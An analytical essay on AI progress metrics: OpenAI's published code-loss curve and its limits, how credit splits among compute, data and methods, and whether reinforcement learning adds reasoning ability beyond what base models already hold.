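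Pachocki argues that developers should track loss because it outlasts other measures. GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it would make little sense to run GPT-2 on most modern ones. He thinks loss should stay informative however abilities change. In his account, all these abilities come from the same process. A developer pretrains a model to predict text, then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out abilities already latent in it.

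GPT-2 and GPT-3 also fit his account, since GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. But he leaves them out of the series on code because their training text makes their loss on code a poor indicator of their general ability.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same test text, with the same tokenizer (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That puts MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss determines ability, the two should be about equally capable after similar post-training, but nobody has published that comparison.

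### Almost three years with little change in loss

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Losses started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss is far lower than GPT-5.2's. A still unreleased model has an even lower loss.

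Models became noticeably more capable for users even though the loss had been flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index and GPT-5.2 scored 153.8, a gain of 28 points. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, a gain of 13 points over GPT-5.2.

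The second gain took only about nine months, so the index rose faster once the loss started to fall. How much faster depends on the starting point. The index rose by an average of about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and by nearly 18 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. But most of the earlier growth came after early 2024, when the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. On those figures, the best score rose almost as fast while the loss was flat as it did while the loss was falling.

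This is partly because the index and the loss measure different things. Epoch tests finished products, with their post-training and written reasoning, while OpenAI measured the loss on base models. Pachocki lists as a limit of his measure that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, leads to a "drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering the loss.

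Cost can also fall while loss stays the same. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a smaller model, each answer became cheaper, and the company could afford to let the model reason for longer.

GPT-4.5 is informative because its loss was unusually low for its release date. Mowshowitz says that it and GPT-5.5 scored similarly. If he means similar to each other, OpenAI had a base model with about the same loss as GPT-5.5's at least a year earlier, and it was poorly received when released. Any advantage GPT-5.5 has must then come from its post-training, its use of inference compute, or qualities of the base model that loss on code doesn't capture.

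None of this refutes the claim that abilities come from pretraining. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which is why OpenAI went on to train reasoning models. If so, the gains of 2023 to 2025 came from drawing out abilities that GPT-4's level of prediction had made possible. Testing this would require measuring how much ability a base model has before post-training brings it out, and nobody can do that in advance. If we count every later improvement as latent in the earlier model, then improvement while the loss stays flat could never be evidence against the theory.

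The practical disagreement is over whether post-training will soon reach a limit set by the base model. If it will, the fall in loss during 2026 matters a great deal, because it raises that limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. If so, a developer could still make enormous progress even if its loss never fell again.

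GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that a lower loss doesn't always make a better product. It belongs to the generation with the big drop in loss, but in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that feedback on it has been mostly negative. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. These faults may well come from post-training, which can make a good base model worse as well as better.

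### Time on the horizontal axis

OpenAI plotted its models' losses against the date it released or evaluated each one. A scaling law relates loss to training compute, and Raschka would like to see that graph. He rightly welcomes the published one as evidence that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau. But without compute figures, the same fall in loss could mean that OpenAI used a hundred times more compute with an old method or about the same amount with a much better one.

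OpenAI's own explanation includes both. Pachocki attributes the steep acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, with AI already contributing to the design of the most recent models. His colleague Boaz Barak sums up the process in a post quoted by Mowshowitz: a lower number means a better model, clever ideas can lower the number, and better models are better at having clever ideas. Compute doesn't appear in that summary. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers loss to compute as a measure for the same reason, since so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each operation. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

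The graph is therefore better evidence about the second link, from loss to ability, than about the first. Even that evidence is limited, because almost everything about OpenAI's models improved between 2022 and 2026, so almost any measure that rose or fell steadily would correlate with their abilities. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the mathematics results. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking answers began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He doesn't doubt this account, but asks how strong the correlation is and how much of it comes from everything improving at once.

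Besides a different base, a newer model may have had more reinforcement learning or more time to reason about each problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To separate these influences, OpenAI could give several base models the same post-training and reasoning budget, then test them on the same problems. If ability rose in step with falling loss, that would be much better evidence than the dates.

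### Is the shape of the graph real?

Toby Ord's essay on the scaling paradox stressed how slowly loss falls with compute. According to Mowshowitz, Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample can still be useful for comparing models tested on the same text, because a hard passage is hard for all of them and largely cancels out. The small sample is more of a problem if its code is unusual, since a model might then improve on that code without improving as much elsewhere.

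A change of tokenizer is another possible cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. OpenAI switched to o200k, which has roughly 200,000, with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this change.

A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which raise the loss per token. Suppose o200k cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph shows too little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the effect can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

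Measuring loss on code could exaggerate that fall. Training on more code lowers the loss on code, whether or not a model gets better at anything else. Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to use more code, as programming became one of the main uses of its models. If the snapshot is recent enough to contain code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, later ones might also predict that code unusually well, especially if they were trained on similar output.

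A series of loss measurements on several kinds of text would settle much of this. If loss on novels, legal opinions and mathematical papers fell along with loss on code in 2026, a change in the training mix could hardly be the main cause of the fall. Huang and colleagues found that benchmark scores track loss best when the text resembles the task, so loss on mathematical papers would also be the natural measure to compare with the mathematics results. Pachocki says comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 with modern models on general text would be informative, but he chose to publish the numbers that OpenAI relies on most.

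Comparisons between companies are even harder, he acknowledges, because developers train on different data mixtures and use different test sets. Microsoft could use OpenAI's tokenizer and was allowed to use its private code, but Anthropic and Google are unlikely to get the same access. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte, which removes the main effect of the tokenizer, and agree on other test sets. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together a shared set fairly easily.

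### Abilities assigned to losses afterwards

OpenAI drew up the table of losses and abilities after seeing what each model could do. It looks like a set of thresholds, with fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99, productive reasoning at 0.91, and new mathematics at 0.76. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't at all clear beforehand.

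Losses also exist only for the models that OpenAI chose to train. If a model with a loss of 0.91 can't do something and another with a loss of 0.76 can, the ability might have appeared at 0.90 or 0.77, or because of a change in post-training that had nothing to do with loss. A real threshold would appear at the same loss in checkpoints of models of different sizes, as it did in the work of Du and colleagues. OpenAI must have similar checkpoints. But Du's threshold held for a single mixture of text and a single tokenizer, and OpenAI has changed both over the years.

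The essay's one prediction is that further transformative abilities will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. This makes the forecast hard to check, because almost any striking result from a model in that range could count as a success, and if there were none, the ability might have gone untested. A forecast that named a task and a success rate would test the theory much better, but such forecasts are hard to make, which is consistent with the poor record of forecasts for individual benchmarks.

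He also lists a milder form of this problem, which is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He thinks it is worth following because improvements can be expected to bring entirely new abilities. If the loss keeps falling on schedule, a developer can predict roughly when new abilities will appear, but not what they will be.

The irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is also unknown, which makes the difference between two losses hard to interpret. The table shows what the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would mean under three invented values for the irreducible loss. The compute figures are only illustrative, because they assume that reducible loss falls with compute as it does on the refitted Chinchilla curve, which describes web text and an older training recipe.

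| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed between 0.91 and 0.76 | Equivalent increase in compute | Further increase needed to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 41 times | 25 times |

If the floor is 0.3, the models can still improve a lot and the next step takes little compute. If it is 0.6, the same step takes ten times as much compute, or an equally large improvement in methods. OpenAI's published values don't show which floor is closer to the truth.

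As models approach the floor, Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly and each small improvement to bring a larger leap in intelligence. The earlier example of rare calculations shows how this could happen, but the average loss would fall by the same small amount if the model had learned only the formatting habits of OpenAI's programmers. His expectation also makes the theory hard to disprove, because growing abilities support it whether the loss is falling quickly or barely moving. Only a large drop in loss with no new abilities would clearly count against it.

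### Loss as a limit on development

These weaknesses matter more because Pachocki wants to use the numbers to regulate development. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He forecasts that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he hasn't said where the first limit should be.

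A cap on loss can be useful even if loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. It limits gains from better methods as well as from bigger computers, whereas a cap on compute would still let developers get more out of each operation. It also applies to a base model before anyone knows what the model can do. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits, and Altman described the essay as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

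If Mowshowitz reads the graph correctly, loss was nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the 28-point gain on Epoch's index. Larsen and colleagues support a cap because it would give people more time, but they worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap were lifted or broken, a company could apply all of those methods at once and quickly catch up with the original trend.

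Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress, although he says it misses at least half the picture. He has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if nobody can compare them between companies at first, because the change within each family of models is already informative. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing complicates this, because American securities rules restrict what it can say until 14 December 2026, and publishing a number that it left out of its listing documents could expose it to legal challenges. A long series of losses from a second developer would show whether OpenAI was alone in making rapid progress for years while its loss stayed nearly flat.

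## How much of the progress is due to compute rather than to data and methods?

OpenAI's graph of falling losses can't show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs. To separate the effect of compute from that of data and methods in language models in general, researchers use algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If a new method reaches the same loss or test score as an old one with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. Despite the name, most estimates also count gains from better training text. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

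Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, a developer who uses five times as much compute gets a result that would have taken fifteen times as much with last year's methods. Researchers call the product of compute and efficiency "effective compute". On the refitted Chinchilla curve, five times the compute removes 25% of the reducible loss, and fifteen times removes 38%.

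Because the effects of compute and efficiency multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit between them on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows a hundredfold and efficiency tenfold, compute accounts for two of the three tenfold increases, or two-thirds of the credit. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute's share is 59%.

### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first large estimate. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training-set sizes and losses on Wikipedia or newspaper text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

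L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which parameters and tokens become more productive. The fit omits E because the data were insufficient to estimate it. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

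Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the fall in predicted perplexity, averaging over the possible ways of assigning credit. Larger models and datasets account for 59% of the improvement from the recurrent networks of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, and 93% of the improvement from a transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. They think the most likely reason for the increase is that spending on compute grew faster than methods improved.

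The 22,000 figure is a yearly rate extended over nine years, and no two models in their data show a gain that large, or even one of 10,000. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how badly this can distort the estimate. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but a developer with better methods might use less data because it can win without more, or use more because good engineers tend to be good at both methods and data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on which tendency he built in.

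The estimate by Ho and colleagues may be too high. Their fit gives data an exponent of about 0.04, but controlled experiments give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this gap means that they overstated the growth rate ninefold, and a yearly tripling would shrink to a yearly gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

Later estimates mostly use benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, then attributes the rest of the progress among leading models to efficiency. Its central estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50. Each family contains only four models, and the estimated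 effect of compute differs between families. Using Llama 2 gives an efficiency improvement of a factor of 4 a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from post-training. These figures describe catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because developers can copy methods and use the outputs of models that others have already trained.

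Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. His estimate includes data and post-training, and he admits it might change from day to day. The table combines his range with fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share of the credit |
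|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

We therefore can't tell from past models whether compute caused most of the progress. Several estimates agree on roughly a threefold gain a year, but their agreement may be partly luck. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that come from very different sources: a fit to past models' losses, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and the falling price of open models.

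### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. (The team includes everyone who wrote *Meek Models*.) They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects overlap. Including published estimates for better text, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to only about 76.

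Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls with a larger exponent as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the budget. At a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they extrapolate that moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing compute contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

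This is a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the figures it quotes from an earlier version of the paper reach more than 20,000 at a budget of 10²³ operations. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so more careful tuning might narrow the gap.

If an invention's value depends on scale, efficiency can seem to grow even when nobody invents anything new. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead, the model stays twice as efficient every year, so its yearly progress is zero.

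Multiplying five by three is then wrong, because some of the threefold gain depends on the fivefold growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this criticism of the usual model, in which capability is efficiency times compute. It considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Gundlach and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for small developers. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that hardware gained over ten years under Moore's law.

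Scale can't explain all of the progress, however. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its post even though training compute grew little, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

### Better text or better models?

Models with the same loss can differ in ability if they were trained on different data, so loss is a poor way to compare training texts. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) therefore compared models by their test scores. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text dataset and an openly published model recipe (an architecture, an optimiser and their settings). They trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

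The training recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The texts range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a classifier filters for pages likely to improve a model. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The effects of text and recipe were nearly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

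If the gains from data and methods multiply, the total efficiency gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, and by 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶, an increase of at least 25,000 times. On the same scale, compute therefore accounts for about 73% of the progress in pretraining. But this calculation assumes that an efficiency gain measured in tiny models also holds for the largest ones.

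The experiment's strength is control. Patel and Han changed the text while keeping the recipe fixed, and the other way round, so the problem that Whitfill found in historical data doesn't arise. Its weakness is size. A budget of 10¹⁹ operations is 400 times smaller than GPT-2's and 2 million times smaller than GPT-4's, and several things could change over that distance:

- Filtering probably matters more for a small model, which has little capacity to waste. Patel and Han suggest that a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from it, while strict filtering would leave it too little to read without dozens of repetitions.
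- The amount of text hardly matters at this scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations train about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText would be enough. A large run needs far more.
- Many improvements to models keep large runs from failing, for instance when gradients explode or memory runs out. A small run is much less likely to fail in these ways, so the experiment gives such improvements little credit.

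The first of these would make 12.0 too high for large models. The second would make it too low, and the third would make 3.7 too low. Nobody can therefore confidently apply the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to frontier models. Even small-scale estimates of the gain from better methods differ. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year at fixed data and model size, which would compound to 17 over six years rather than 3.7.

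The gain from data also depends on what someone wants the model to do. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data deserves most of the credit for algorithmic progress. A year later, he said that Llama 2 probably beats the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 and at modelling old internet spam. Nobody tests for those abilities, so replacing spam with science in the training data looks like an improvement with no losses.

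### Small new models and large old ones

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her best-known evidence is that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. She finds the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

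The small Llama 3 and Falcon differ less in training compute than in parameter count, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 4 × 10²⁴. Llama, the better model, therefore had about 1/22 as many parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large gain in efficiency. In a more direct comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3, which used the same training compute.

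In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, seems to argue the opposite. He found a pattern in decades of research on problems such as chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Beren's explanation is that a built-in assumption saves a small model from having to learn something, but no such assumption fits the real world perfectly. With enough compute and data, a method that assumes less will therefore overtake one that assumes more.

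Hooker's and Sutton's arguments are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Hooker compares models from different years that were made with different recipes, so her examples don't show that compute has stopped helping within a single recipe. Sutton compares how different kinds of method perform as compute grows, and he doesn't claim that every method improves.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested that last point. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used nearly the same methods throughout. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They estimated some of these values from benchmarks. The horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A single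 slope explained 91% of the variation within families, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. More compute increased ability in both families, though two families are a small sample.

More compute produces progress only if nothing else limits the model. Beren lists five requirements: an objective that the model can keep improving on, text with enough left to learn, an architecture that can express what is learned, an optimiser that remains stable, and infrastructure that can run the training. If OpenAI had scaled up GPT-2's recipe without collecting more text, it would soon have failed the second requirement. Under the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for repeated data, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are equivalent to at most about 144 billion tokens of fresh text, however often a model reads them, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

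Disappointing results from expensive models don't refute Sutton either, because they may be due to the data or methods. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, counts costly models from Meta and xAI as failed experiments. But he also quotes Elon Musk's explanation that xAI was "not built right first time around".

### Two meanings of "compute alone"

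All these decompositions treat methods and data as separate from compute, but developers use compute to get both. They find better methods by running experiments, and if an improvement appears only at large scale, the experiments must be large too. They make synthetic data by running models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the teacher's training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if only the student's training is counted, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute.

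"Compute alone" can therefore mean a larger run of a fixed recipe, or it can mean a larger total budget, including experiments, synthetic data and teacher models. Whitfill and colleagues model the second case. They assume that experimental compute is what limits the discovery of better methods, and that ideas may get harder to find as efficiency rises. If experiments and training take constant shares of the budget, then in the long run

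growth of the time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic. Here s is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same, and r is how fast efficiency grows relative to experimental compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger runs and r for the indirect effect of better methods.

With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and r is about 0.68. If compute growth then slowed by half on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2-fold a year, efficiency growth in this model would also slow, to 1.7-fold, and effective compute would grow only 3.9-fold. If methods improved independently of compute, effective compute would still grow 6.7-fold. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute and projected that AI models would reach a 50%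 time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

They acknowledge that their main assumption can be disputed, because it leaves no independent role for researchers. The assumption is hard to test against history, since compute, research staff and capability all grew together. It also implies that a developer buys the field's progress with its own budget, although published methods let developers benefit from experiments that others paid for.

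The answer depends on whether scaling compute means using more of it on a fixed recipe or increasing the total budget, which includes experiments. For a fixed recipe, compute accounts for between 29% and 93% of the progress in the estimates above, depending on the method and the years compared, and a recipe that includes a fixed text eventually stops improving. For the total budget, compute could account for nearly all the progress if the model of Whitfill and colleagues is right. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 but more experiments, so a larger pretraining run can't explain its improvement, though a larger total budget might.

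In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests, and if that share has risen, the totals overstate the growth of research compute.

Progress from a larger compute budget still depends on people who know what to try. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by testing one change after another. If AI systems took over that work, compute would supply research labour as well as run experiments, and a larger total compute budget would come closer to being enough by itself to produce progress.

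## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning and reasoning escape the problem?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text, and its loss gives every token equal weight. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for its own complete answers, which a person or a program scores. If compute spent this way directly improves useful work, the loose connection between pretraining loss and usefulness matters much less.

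### Scoring whole answers

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was an early demonstration. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the usual training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from helping a user. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that the reward model scored its answers higher.

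Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3 should have a clearly lower loss at predicting text. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good responses. Much of the difference probably came from making existing knowledge usable, since GPT-3 had been trained to continue text rather than answer questions, so the preference doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including HellaSwag, though mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced the decline.

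Human ratings are slow and expensive. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring. It can compare the final answer with a known one, run unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should) or pass a formal proof to a verifier. Training then tries to maximise

J = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a problem, y is an answer the model itself writes, and r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over problems and answers.

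In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, say 16. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive result and lowers it for those with a negative one. If 4 of the 16 answers are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these numbers by their spread.) If all 16 are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all 16 wrong 98% of the time.

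Feedback in reinforcement learning is relevant but sparse. An answer with its reasoning can run to 16,000 tokens, and a verdict of right or wrong on it provides at most one bit of information. In pretraining, each of those tokens would supply a correction. The reducible loss on 16,000 tokens totals about 3,600 bits at Chinchilla's level on the refitted curve. The comparison is crude, since a bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about how people phrase things. But it shows why reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right.

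### Why reasoning leaves the loss unchanged

Models trained on checkable problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI reports that this produces large gains in ability with no fall in loss. Researchers measure loss on fixed test text, to which the model can't add its own reasoning, so these gains don't lower the loss.

Suppose the test text contains the line "347 × 286 = 99,242". The model must predict the answer immediately after the equals sign, with about the same amount of computation per token as it uses for easier tokens. If it can write first, it can put down 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and then add them. Each step is easy, and later tokens can draw on earlier ones. A thousand tokens of reasoning also multiply the computation behind the answer by about a thousand. But the test text doesn't include the partial products, so the model still assigns "99,242" the same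 low probability there. The loss measures how well the model predicts an answer from the question alone, while a user gets an answer based on both the question and the reasoning.

Reasoning helps only if it makes progress toward an answer, and reinforcement learning makes useful reasoning more frequent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes, in summarizing earlier research, that base models already backtrack and check their work occasionally. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds any ability or only brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining.

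### New ability or better aim?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

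An invented test with two problems shows why the choice of k matters.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| pass@16 | 62% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good as the base model on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model can.

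Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

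Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The trained model's answers to two competition problems also had low perplexity under a base model, which means the base model could easily have written them. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions that were already within its reach. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

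*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports them with a smaller case, 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before this training, the model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts.

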